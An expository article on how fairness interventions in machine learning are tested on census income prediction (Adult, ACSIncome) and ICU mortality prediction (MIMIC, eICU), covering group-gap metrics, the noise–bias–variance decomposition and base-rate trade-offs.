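# Income and ICU Mortality Prediction as Test Cases for Fairness Interventions

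## The two prediction tasks and how group gaps are measured

Machine-learning models that predict facts about people often make more mistakes for some groups than for others, or give one group favourable predictions more often. Researchers have developed many methods, called fairness interventions, to reduce these differences. Some change the data before training, some change the training itself, and others, called post-processing methods, adjust the scores or decision thresholds of a trained model. Testing an intervention requires records of real people that include both an outcome to predict and the groups those people belong to. Few public datasets meet this requirement, so researchers repeatedly use the same ones.

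Much of this work has used two prediction tasks. One is to predict from US census surveys whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other is to predict from hospital records whether a patient in an intensive care unit (ICU) will die. Irene Chen and colleagues used both in 2018, when they split group gaps into noise, bias and variance.

A protected group here means people who share an attribute such as sex, race or age. A group gap is the difference between such groups in a stated measure, such as error rate. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, either high income or death.

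### Predicting income from census surveys

Adult, the older of the two income datasets, has 48,842 rows and 14 attributes. Each row describes one person who answered the March 1994 round of the Current Population Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs to track employment. The attributes include age, sex, race, education, occupation, marital status, weekly working hours and capital gains. The model uses them to predict whether the person's yearly income exceeds $50,000. According to the dataset's official UCI Machine Learning Repository page, *Adult* (1996), Barry Becker kept only respondents over 16 who had an income above $100, worked at least some hours a week and carried a survey weight above 1. The dataset therefore excludes people without work, so any gap between men and women measured on Adult is a gap among workers.

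Becker and Ronny Kohavi, of the computer company Silicon Graphics, donated Adult to the repository in 1996. They meant it for benchmarking learning algorithms on socially relevant data, rather than for fairness research, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data. The documentation was so thin that Adult's exact source stayed unclear for 25 years. Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced it in *Retiring Adult* (2021) by comparing Adult's columns with more than 400 candidate variables in the 1994 survey. Thirteen of the 15 columns, counting income, matched exactly. One that did not, "fnlwgt", is a weight that the Census Bureau computes to make its sample represent the population, not a characteristic of the person.

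Ding and colleagues reconstructed how Adult became a fairness benchmark. The earliest fairness paper they found that used it was published in 2009 by Toon Calders and colleagues, who chose it partly because it includes sex and race. A paper from the year before had used a German credit dataset, but that dataset has only 1,000 rows and was never as widely used. In 2013, Richard Zemel and colleagues made Adult popular with a method called learning fair representations, which re-encodes the data so that the groups receive positive predictions at equal rates while preserving as much of the other information as possible. Researchers then needed to compare new methods with earlier ones, which had been tested on Adult. The software packages AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn later included it among their few standard examples. By 2021, Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used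 it.

They proposed a replacement, ACSIncome, which draws on the American Community Survey. About 3.5 million households receive that survey each year, and federal law obliges them to answer. The 2018 version of ACSIncome has 1,664,500 rows, again one per person, and the filters imitate Adult's: over 16, at least one working hour a week, an income of at least $100. The model receives ten features:

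- age, sex and race
- educational attainment, occupation and class of worker (private employee, government employee, self-employed and so on)
- usual weekly working hours
- marital status, place of birth and relationship to the household's reference person

ACSIncome has the same $50,000 cut-off as Adult so that it can replace Adult, but a smaller share of earners made more than that in 1994 than in 2018, which changes the measured gaps. Researchers can also select the data by state, for all fifty states and Puerto Rico, and by year, from 2014 to 2018, so they can train a model on one population and test it on another.

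The ten survey answers in ACSIncome are not enough to determine whether a person's income is above $50,000. Predicting "not above $50,000" for everyone is correct 63.1% of the time. Logistic regression reaches 77.1%, and gradient-boosted decision trees, a stronger method that adds up the outputs of many small trees, reach 79.7%. Even the stronger model is wrong for about one person in five, which leaves many errors that could fall unevenly across groups.

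Researchers still use Adult. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), a comparison involving 11,000 trained models, gave particular weight to ACSIncome as a larger and more modern version of Adult. But *FairRF* (2026) tests its intervention on Adult's 1994 data, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) evaluates on both Adult and the newer census tasks.

### Predicting death in intensive care

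Intensive care records are dense because staff monitor patients around the clock. MIMIC-III, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, has an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results per hospital admission (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The charted observations include heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, recorded roughly every hour. The database also holds medications, procedures, clinical notes, billing codes and dates of death.

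Its successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital, and Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe it in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. For data from many hospitals, researchers use eICU, which Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) present in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*. eICU grew out of a Philips service that lets staff monitor ICU patients remotely.

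| Database | Hospitals | Years | ICU stays | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (adults) | 1 | 2001–2012 | 53,423 | 38,597 | 11.5% |
| MIMIC-IV, version 2.2 | 1 | 2008–2019 | 73,181 | 50,920 | 11.6% |
| eICU | 208 | 2014–2015 | 200,859 | 139,367 | 9.0% |

MIMIC-IV has since grown. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024) extends to 2022 and contains 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover 2008 to 2012 but use different patient identifiers, so a model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV may be tested on patients from its training set. The maintainers therefore publish a subset of MIMIC-III without the shared patients. eICU is independent of both databases because the Boston hospital does not take part in the Philips programme.

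Researchers have to build a prediction task from each of these databases, and their choices vary between studies, unlike with ACSIncome. For example, in *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) started from an early version of MIMIC-IV and kept each patient's first ICU stay if the patient was at least 15 and the stay lasted between 12 hours and 10 days. They then dropped stays with less than 24 hours of records, which left 43,005 stays, one per patient. The model uses 164 features from the first 24 hours, with measurements averaged by the hour: 122 clinical measurements, 5 demographic and 4 admission variables, and 33 flags for other illnesses. It predicts whether the patient dies before leaving the hospital.

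The length-of-stay rule excludes patients who die within hours of arriving, so the task covers only later deaths. The illness flags come from billing codes, which trained coders assign from the signed notes of the whole hospitalisation, so these inputs can contain information that clinicians did not have at hour 24. To guard against a related leak, other researchers take the first 30 hours of data and discard the last six, so that measurements from just before a death don't reveal the outcome. Meng and colleagues skipped that step because 96% of the patients who died had more than 30 hours of measurements before death.

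The 24-hour window has a precedent in APACHE IV, a scoring system that hospitals use. It uses logistic regression to estimate a patient's probability of death from first-day data on physiological measurements, chronic illnesses, treatments and admission diagnosis. These estimates are mainly used to compare units. If the predicted risks of a unit's patients add up to 50 deaths and 60 patients die, the unit has done worse than expected for its mix of patients. Managers look for policies to copy in the units that do better. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality in the ICU* (van Schaik, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a model built for the same kind of comparison.

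The ICU databases became fairness test cases for much the same reasons as Adult. Researchers outside the hospital can get them, and they record demographics and, with little doubt, whether a patient died in hospital. *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC-IV* also stresses that an open database lets others reproduce a prediction study. By 2021, Meng and colleagues had listed several fairness studies on MIMIC-III that compared patients by ethnicity, sex, age, language and type of insurance, and mortality was among the most common outcomes. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* used both MIMIC-III and eICU.

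Some groups are still small despite the large totals. Caucasian patients account for 77% of the stays in eICU and African American patients for 11%, but Native American patients account for only 1,700 stays. At the database's overall death rate, about 150 of those stays would end in death, and a test set of one-fifth of the data would include about 30 of those deaths. Each additional missed death would then raise the group's miss rate by more than three percentage points. To comply with privacy rules, eICU also puts all patients over 89 into a single age category.

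Anyone can download the income data. For MIMIC, MIT requires researchers to take a course in research on human subjects, obtain credentials from the repository PhysioNet and sign a data use agreement that bars them from sharing the data or trying to identify patients. eICU has similar terms. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned of significant delays in reviewing applications (*Latest News*, 2026). Since July 2025, it has also blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain datasets because of a US Justice Department rule. PhysioNet tells researchers to run language models on their own machines or verify that an online service retains none of the MIMIC data they send it.

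### The measures, on one set of counts

Suppose a model gives each person a risk of either 0.8 or 0.2 and predicts that the outcome will occur for everyone at 0.8. The counts below are fictional, with 200 people in each group.

| Predicted risk | Group A, has outcome | Group A, does not | Group B, has outcome | Group B, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (positive prediction) | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
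| 0.2 (negative prediction) | 20 | 80 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 70 | 130 |

The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of people with the outcome who the model predicts won't have it. It is 20 of 100, or 20%, in group A and 30 of 70, or about 43%, in group B. One minus the miss rate is the true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who the model predicts will have it. It is 20 of 100, or 20%, in group A and 10 of 130, or about 8%, in group B.

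Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, regardless of actual outcomes. Here half of group A and a quarter of group B receive positive predictions, a gap of 25 percentage points. Equalized odds holds when every group has the same miss rate and the same false positive rate. Here the miss rates differ by 23 points and the false positive rates by 12. Equal opportunity is a looser version that requires only equal miss rates.

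A model is calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of p, a share p have the outcome. Of the people with a predicted risk of 0.8, 80 of 100 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B have the outcome, which is 80% in both groups. At 0.2, the share is 20% in both groups, so the model is perfectly calibrated for each.

Two more measures use the scores without any threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, with ties counting half:

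AUROC = P(score with outcome > score without) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, and comes to 0.80 in group A and 0.75 in group B. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for the rest:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. Each person whose outcome matches the prediction contributes 0.04 and everyone else contributes 0.64, so the average is 0.16 in both groups.

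So a researcher who reported accuracy (80% in each group), calibration and the Brier score for this model would find no gap at all, and one who reported miss rates would find group B's more than twice as high as group A's. Neither has made a mistake. The difference comes from the base rates, 50% in group A and 35% in group B, and a little algebra makes the connection explicit. Write b for the base rate, FNR and FPR for the two error rates, and v for the share of positive predictions that are correct (0.8 in both groups). Among n people the model finds b(1 − FNR)n true positives, and each brings (1 − v)/v false positives with it. Dividing by the (1 − b)n people without the outcome gives

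FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

If two groups share v and the miss rate but differ in b, their false positive rates must differ. Ding and colleagues point out that a calibrated model cannot also have equal error rates across groups with different base rates unless its predictions are perfect. An intervention that closes one gap on either task may therefore open another, which a paper may not show if it leaves out the relevant measure.

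In real ICU data, too, groups with the same AUROC can differ on other measures. van Schaik and colleagues computed group measures for a mortality model trained on eICU data, counting every predicted risk above 0.05 as a positive prediction. The AUROC was 0.928 for both African American and Hispanic patients, but the model predicted death for 21.3% of the African American patients and 18.3% of the Hispanic patients, and it missed 12.5% of deaths in one group and 15.1% in the other. A gap can also look larger as a ratio than as a difference. Across all the racial groups in the data, the lowest rate of positive prediction is only 3.3 percentage points below the highest, but that makes it 85% of the highest.

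The same paper also compared diagnoses instead of races. The model predicted death for 86% of cardiac arrest patients and 1% of patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a treatable complication of diabetes. This gap is very large by demographic parity, but it should not be closed, because cardiac arrest is far deadlier. Demographic parity makes most sense when a positive prediction stands for something desirable that groups might deserve in equal shares, which is much easier to imagine for a prediction of high income than for a prediction of death.

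A gap can also come from how staff fill in records. ICU staff rate consciousness on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 3 means completely unresponsive, but some units also enter a 3 for patients who are merely sedated. An older mortality model had a false positive rate of 36% in the units that recorded the most 3s and 15% in the units that recorded the fewest. Van Schaik and colleagues designed a newer model to withstand this, and it lowered the rates to 18% and 10%. They call the result encouraging, which is fair for false positives, but the share of deaths missed changed less. It rose from 8% to 11% in the units with the most 3s and fell from 31% to 28% in those with the fewest.

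Some researchers report worst-group performance, which is the model's performance on the group where it does worst, instead of the difference between groups. The difference can shrink simply because the model gets worse on the better-served group, but that does not improve worst-group performance.

### A benchmark without a decision

Nobody needs a model to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. A lender can ask for a payslip, and the survey already records income. One objection to the income task is therefore that fairness concerns how people are treated, and a prediction that nobody acts on doesn't affect how anyone is treated. Equalising error rates on Adult would then remove no injustice, and it would be unclear whether overestimating or underestimating someone's income is the harmful error.

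Ding and colleagues answer that their datasets are meant for comparing methods of reaching a given fairness measure, seeing how the measures relate to one another in concrete settings, and testing whether a method still works on another population. They note that social scientists use census data to study inequality, but advise against basing conclusions about inequality purely on their own datasets. They also concede that benchmarking on data with few members of some subgroup can give people the illusion that they have checked for fairness.

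The reply works for claims about methods. One can test statistically whether a threshold adjustment equalises the rates of positive prediction, and how much it reduces accuracy, without specifying a decision that the predictions would inform. But a paper that concludes the loss was worth accepting has to weigh it against some use of the predictions, and the income task has no such use.

The ICU task seems more useful, since death matters and hospitals use the predictions to compare units. But they do this by adding up predicted risks, which requires no threshold and no verdict on any single patient, so a miss rate at a risk threshold of 0.05 doesn't correspond to a decision here either. Calibration within each group matters most for this use. If a model understates the risk of Black patients, for example, a hospital that treats many of them will appear to have more deaths than expected, however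 good its care.

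## Splitting a group gap into noise, bias and variance

A model can make more errors on one group than on another because the recorded variables carry less information about that group's outcomes (noise), the type of model suits the group's data badly (bias), or the training set contains too few of the group's members (variance). In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split the group gap into three terms, one for each cause. They objected to the common practice of constraining a model as soon as a gap appears, which usually makes it less accurate. They argued that researchers should instead collect more data if the gap comes from missing variables or too few training examples.

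### The three terms

For a single person, the definitions rest on two predictions. The optimal prediction is the likelier outcome given everything recorded about the person, including group membership. The main prediction is the majority vote among the models that one learning algorithm would produce from many different training sets of the same size. At that point in the data:

- Noise, or Bayes error, is the chance that the person's actual outcome differs from the optimal prediction.
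- Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal prediction and 0 if they agree.
- Variance is the share of training sets that lead to a model which disagrees with the main prediction.

"Bias" is a technical term here and does not refer to prejudice.

Suppose someone has a 70% chance of a high income, and 80% of the possible training sets produce a model that predicts a high income. The main prediction matches the optimal one, so the bias is 0, the noise is 0.3 and the variance is 0.2. The expected error is less than their sum, because a model that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck. The decomposition therefore multiplies the noise by 0.6, which is twice the share of models that match the optimal prediction, minus one. The error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.38. Calculating it directly gives the same answer, since 80% of the models are wrong with probability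 0.3 and 20% are wrong with probability 0.7.

Variance has a weight too. It counts as positive where the main prediction is optimal and negative where it isn't, because disagreeing with a wrong majority reduces error. With N, B and V as the weighted averages over a group's members, the group's expected error is N + B + V, and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

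The same formula holds for miss rates if one averages only over people with the outcome, and for false positive rates if one averages only over people without it. It also holds for squared error, where every weight is 1. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the gaps of two models so that the unknown noise cancels. Strictly, this works only for squared error, because the weight on the noise in the other measures depends on the model.

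### Why unequal noise limits every model

The best possible model always makes the optimal prediction, so it has no bias or variance, and its gap between groups equals the difference in noise. When the noise differs, a model can have no gap only if its bias and variance differ between the groups by just enough to cancel that difference. Such a model makes errors that the best one would avoid. The only alternative is to change the noise, which requires information that the current variables don't contain.

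If the noise is 15% for men and 5% for women, for example, no model can have an error rate below 15% for men. Equal error rates then require about ten extra errors per hundred women, and no man benefits from them. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) call this levelling down in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* and consider it especially undesirable in health care. Miss rates are easier to equalise, since a lower threshold for one group will find more of its high earners. But lowering the threshold also adds false positives and raises total error above its minimum.

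Each term calls for a different remedy. The table combines the advice of Chen and colleagues with that of Petersen and colleagues.

| Term that differs | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple for one group's pattern, or the groups' patterns differ and the model cannot tell the groups apart | A more flexible model, a separate model for each group, or variables that account for the difference |
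| Variance | The model is very flexible and has few training examples from one group | More examples from that group, or a less flexible model |
| Noise | The recorded variables predict the outcome less well in one group | New or better variables |

These remedies can work against each other. A separate model for each group can reduce bias, but each model then trains on less data, which increases variance. Chen and colleagues tried this first, and error rose in every group. They therefore trained a single model on everyone and left out the protected attribute.

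Variance can differ between groups even when they are the same size. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share a predictor, the same estimation error can hurt one group more than the other if their recorded variables have different distributions. In a particular training sample, the error can even help one group while hurting the other.

In these terms, most fairness interventions offset a difference in noise by adding bias or variance. A group-specific threshold adds bias for one group, and a post-processing method that randomly changes some predictions has an effect similar to adding variance. Chen and colleagues consider adding either justified only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure further variables.

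### Income: fewer errors for women, but more misses

For the income experiment, Chen and colleagues used 32,561 rows of the Adult dataset, 80% for training and the rest for testing. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 105 features. Most of these were yes-or-no versions of categories such as occupation. They did not include sex as a feature.

| | Men | Women |
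|---|---|---|
| Base rate | about 30% | about 10% |
| Miss rate | 38.8% (± 2.6 points) | 44.8% (± 6.4 points) |
| False positive rate | 11.1% (± 1.1 points) | 3.3% (± 0.8 points) |

The total error follows from these rows. Of 1,000 men, about 300 have a high income, and the model misses 116 of them. It also wrongly predicts a high income for 78 of the other 700, for a total of 194 errors, or 19.4%. Of 1,000 women, about 100 have a high income, and the model misses 45 of them. It wrongly predicts a high income for 30 of the other 900, for a total of 75 errors, or 7.5%. The model therefore makes far fewer errors on women overall, but it is more likely to miss a woman with a high income than a man with one. Chen and colleagues measured a gap in total error of 8.5 points, with a margin of 6.9, and the 12-point gap calculated here is within that range.

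The higher miss rate for women is uncertain because the test set contains only about 215 women with a high income. The miss rates differ by six points, but combining the two margins in the table gives that difference a margin of about seven points, so the true difference could be zero. The difference in false positive rates is more certain, at nearly eight points with a margin of less than one and a half.

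### How noisy is income for men and women?

Nobody can observe noise directly, because it depends on each person's true chance of the outcome. Chen and colleagues estimated bounds on it with three methods.

| Method | Noise for men | Noise for women |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 29% | at most 13% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |

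The two distance methods measure how far apart high and low earners are on the recorded variables. The more the two groups overlap, the higher the noise. The nearest-neighbour method predicts each person's income from the five most similar people. If people with nearly identical records have different incomes, no model that uses those records can be right about all of them. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, copying the single nearest neighbour gives an error rate between one and two times the noise. An observed error rate therefore gives an upper and a lower bound on the noise.

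All three methods give men the higher figures, which fits their higher total error. But the bounds contradict each other, since noise for men cannot be both below 4% and above 10%, so the assumptions of at least one method fail on Adult. The nearest-neighbour bounds also assume that a person's neighbours are similar to them. With 105 features, even the closest match may differ in ways that matter, and which match is closest depends on how one scales features such as age and marital status. Poor matches add errors that are not noise, which makes the lower bound too high.

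Even if one accepts the nearest-neighbour bounds, they don't settle how much of the gap in total error comes from noise. They allow a noise difference of 3 to 15 points, and the gap is about 12, so noise could account for anywhere from a quarter of the gap to all of it. Chen and colleagues conclude only that noise "may contribute substantially". The bounds also cover only total error, which is higher for men, and Chen and colleagues published no corresponding estimate for the miss rate, which is higher for women.

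To find out which new variables might help, Chen and colleagues looked for clusters of people with an unusually large gap. On Adult, they split the data by one feature at a time and compared miss rates. Among executives and managers, who make up 12% of the sample, the model missed 41.2% of high-income women and 15.7% of high-income men. In all other occupations, it missed more of both, 54.3% of the women and 46.1% of the men, but the gap was smaller.

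Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers. If so, dividing "manager" into finer categories could narrow the gap. They did not test this, and Adult has no finer categories. The gap could instead reflect base rates. A larger share of male managers may have high incomes, which would push borderline men's predicted probability of a high income above the threshold. Finer job titles might then do little to narrow the gap.

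### ICU mortality: group size does not explain the gap

For the ICU experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted death in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III who had stayed in the ICU for more than 48 hours. The model was a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words in the notes from the first 48 hours, excluding discharge notes. Its AUROC was 0.81.

The study compared the model's error across five self-reported ethnic groups, measuring error as the average probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. Error differed significantly across the groups (p < 0.001). It was highest for patients recorded as "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients. White patients did not have the lowest error even though they made up 71% of the sample, which suggests that the gap did not come only from a shortage of training examples.

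Death rates explain part of the pattern. The "Other" group had the highest death rate, 18.4%, and Hispanic patients the lowest, 10.3%. But Black patients, whose death rate was almost as low at 10.9%, had a very different error rate from Hispanic patients. Miss rates and false positive rates differed less clearly, and most of their confidence intervals overlapped. Asian patients were the exception, with a high false positive rate and a low miss rate.

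Other studies of ICU mortality disagree about ethnic gaps. *Peeking into a black box*, a 2022 audit of a benchmark model trained on MIMIC-III, found that the model performed significantly worse for Black patients than for White patients. It found no such pronounced gap for Asian and Hispanic patients, although they too are small minorities. This also suggests that group size is not the whole explanation. But according to a 2025 review, *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, a later study led by Irene Chen compared ICU mortality errors by race and found no statistically significant differences.

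Chen and colleagues searched for clusters in the notes with a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each note belongs to each of 50 topics. They calculated each group's error rate within each topic, giving more weight to patients whose notes contained more of that topic. The table shows three of the five topics on which the groups' error rates differed most.

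| Group | Patients | Error, cancer | Error, lymphoma | Error, arteries and aneurysms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 583 | 21.6% | 34.3% | 5.4% |
| Black | 2,327 | 25.4% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 832 | 12.3% | 34.9% | 3.8% |
| White | 18,377 | 18.5% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Other | 3,761 | 30.2% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30%. Hispanic patients had the lowest error on the cancer topic and the highest on the lymphoma topic, though lymphoma is a cancer. The reason may be the small number of Hispanic patients. Dividing all 832 of them evenly over 50 topics gives each topic the equivalent of about 17 patients, of whom three or four would be in a test set with a fifth of the data. Chen and colleagues averaged over 50 random splits, but all of these drew on the same few patients.

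They recommended collecting laboratory results and more detailed histories for the cancer patients, because a test with growing training sets suggested that more notes of the same kind would not help. That result makes variance an unlikely cause of the gap, but it doesn't separate noise from bias. They reported only logistic regression for this task, and a more flexible model might have predicted better from the same notes. They gave no noise estimate for the ICU data, and with 10,000 word features such an estimate would be even less reliable than on Adult.

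### Better searches for clusters

Anyone who searches many clusters and reports the largest gaps will pick up some differences that arose by chance. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing that corrects for this. The method sorts the people in the test set by a variable such as age, subtracts the average error from each prediction error, and keeps a running total of the results. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total stays close to zero. A large swing indicates an age at which the errors change, and the method splits the data there. A second pass uses squared errors to test for changes in the spread of the errors.

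Debelak tested this on Adult by adding a constant error of 0.35 to a random forest's predictions for everyone under 25, and random error to its predictions for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. The method detected both errors and did not flag a shuffled control variable, but it did flag education, where Debelak had added no error. SliceLine, a rival tool that needs age and hours in bins, missed both added errors and flagged men instead. This is consistent with the higher total error for men in the 2018 experiment.

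Debelak's *FairTree* also sorts gaps into bias and variance, but defines them differently. Bias is a shift in a group's average error, and variance is the spread of a single model's errors within the group, including noise. Even a perfect model's errors have a variance of p(1 − p) for people with a true risk of p, which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and 0.09 at 10%. Debelak says high variance often indicates too little or poor data about a group. It can also mean that the group's outcomes are hard to predict from these variables, and then more records with the same variables won't help.

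### Later estimates of variance and noise

Variance is the easiest term to measure, because researchers can retrain a model on resampled data and see how often its predictions change. Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained 101 models per task this way in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023). On most fairness benchmarks, gaps in error rates almost disappeared once they accounted for this variance, even without any fairness intervention. They concluded that many published gaps reflect chance variation in a single training run.

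Adult, split by sex, was one of two exceptions. A single random forest missed 11.6% of men and 5.3% of women on average, a gap of 6.3 points. Cooper and colleagues then combined many models and declined to predict for people on whom the models disagreed too often. The version that declined less often had a gap of 5.8 points. The other reduced the gap to 4.1 points, but only by declining to predict for many more people, especially men. Variance therefore explains little of this gap, and the rest comes from bias and noise.

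These figures seem to contradict the 2018 miss rates, which were much higher and were worse for women than for men. The difference is probably in the denominator. Cooper and colleagues define the false negative rate in the usual way, as a share of people with a high income, but their numbers appear to be missed people as a share of the whole group. Multiplying the 2018 miss rates by the share of each group with a high income gives 0.30 × 38.8% = 11.6% for men and 0.10 × 44.8% = 4.5% for women, very close to their figures.

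For noise, the newest estimator comes from Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. If c is a person's true chance of the outcome, the best prediction for that person is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller, so

noise = average of min(c, 1 − c)

They extend this to the lowest possible error for any given group gap. The best rule under such a limit still applies a threshold to c, but moves it away from 0.5 in opposite directions for the two groups. For demographic parity, the thresholds are

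0.5 + λ/(2π₁) for group 1 and 0.5 − λ/(2π₀) for group 0

where π is the group's share of the population and λ controls how far the rule moves towards equal rates. The smaller group's threshold moves further. At λ = 0 the error is simply the noise, and a larger λ shows how many extra errors a smaller gap requires. This puts a number on the limit that Chen and colleagues had proved in general terms.

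On Adult, the estimated minimum was below the error of every fairness method tested except one, which targets a different bound. But nobody knows the true chances for the people in Adult, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them with a logistic regression, and their proofs cover only exact values. If the regression gives 0.9 to people whose true chance is 0.7, the estimated noise for them is 0.1 instead of 0.3. A crude model can overestimate the noise. One that gave everybody Adult's overall base rate of 24% would be calibrated, but its noise estimate would be 24%, although the 2018 random forest was wrong for only about 15% of people. The estimate still depends on having a good model, as it did in 2018.

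Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, instead start with the highest accuracy any model could reach under a fairness constraint, given perfect knowledge of the data distribution. They then measure separately how far a real model falls short of that limit. On standard tabular datasets, they found that the best existing interventions already remove most of the shortfall. This supports the argument for better data, since new interventions could improve little on existing ones.

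One can also find signs of unequal noise without estimating it. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which models trained only on women still performed worse on women than on men for some diseases. A shortage of women in the training data cannot explain this gap. A possible cause is that breast tissue obscures part of the image.

### Does unequal noise make a model unfair?

Chen and colleagues assume that differences in error between groups are discriminatory and ask how to reduce them. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) dispute this assumption in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They argue that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ, so unequal performance is unreliable evidence of unfairness.

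One proposed way to check whether a gap remains among comparable people is to reweight the whole population until its recorded variables match those of a group, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. On ACSIncome, with groups defined by race and ethnicity, reweighting accounted for more of the gaps than it did on a task about public health insurance. Giving the model race and ethnicity as a feature improved its predictions only slightly. Much of the gap on the income task therefore seems to come from differences in work, education and the other recorded variables, and less of it from differences in how those variables relate to income.

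Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a badly fitted model can also pass the check, because it may be equally wrong about comparable people in every group. They call separating this estimation error from noise an important task for future work, seven years after Chen and colleagues proposed their decomposition.

Neither approach can detect biased labels, which Chen and colleagues explicitly left out of scope. Petersen and colleagues explain that random mistakes in a group's recorded outcomes make a model look worse for that group than it is, while systematic mistakes teach the model a wrong pattern. If the test data contain the same systematic mistakes, the model's measured error can be low. Death in hospital is hard to record wrongly, so this is a smaller concern for the ICU task. On Adult, the label can be accurate and still reflect unfair treatment. If an employer underpays a woman and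 her income falls below $50,000 as a result, a model that predicts "below $50,000" is correct, and the decomposition counts no error.

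## How the outcome's definition and frequency shape the gap

The gap between groups also depends on how common the outcome is in each group, and therefore on how researchers define the outcome. For income, the definition rests on a dollar cutoff. For ICU patients, the outcome is death before leaving the hospital, which also depends on decisions by doctors, families and record-keepers, though it seems to leave less room for choice than a dollar cutoff.

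### Why a rarer outcome brings fewer false positives

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 30% of the men and 10% of the women are high earners, roughly the base rates in Adult. A model misses 40% of the high earners in both groups. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is 70% in both.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 300 | 100 |
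| High earners found | 180 | 60 |
| False positives | 77 | 26 |
| People without a high income | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 11.0% | 2.9% |

To find 180 men at 70% precision, the model must make 257 positive predictions, of which 77 are wrong. For women, it makes a third as many false positives, and they are spread over more people. Both rates follow from the identity in the section on measures, here in words:

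FPR = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The random forest that Chen and colleagues trained on Adult had false positive rates of 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, close to those in the made-up example. Its error rates imply a precision of about 70% for men and 65% for women. The first factor of the identity is 3.9 times as large for men as for women, and the measured false positive rate is 3.4 times as large. The other two factors nearly cancel out, so most of the gap comes from the base rates.

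*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal precision at least one of the error rates had to differ.

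Equalising the false positive rates in the income example would sharply reduce the model's precision or the number of high earners it finds. To raise the women's rate to 11%, the model would have to wrongly predict a high income for 99 women instead of 26, and its precision for women would fall to 38%. To lower the men's rate to 2.9% while keeping 70% precision, it could find only 47 of the 300 high-earning men, a miss rate of 84%.

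### Calibration and equal error rates

A calibrated score can still have different precision in two groups at the same threshold, because one group's scores may lie further above it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example using a score constructed to be calibrated, with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The last column shows the results when only group B's threshold is lowered.

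| | Group A, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| Miss rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Precision | 73.1% | 68.5% | about 54% |

The lower threshold nearly equalises both error rates, but the identity then gives a precision of about 54% for group B. The scores are still calibrated, but people with equal risks can get different predictions. For example, a person with a 40% risk gets a positive prediction in group B and a negative one in group A.

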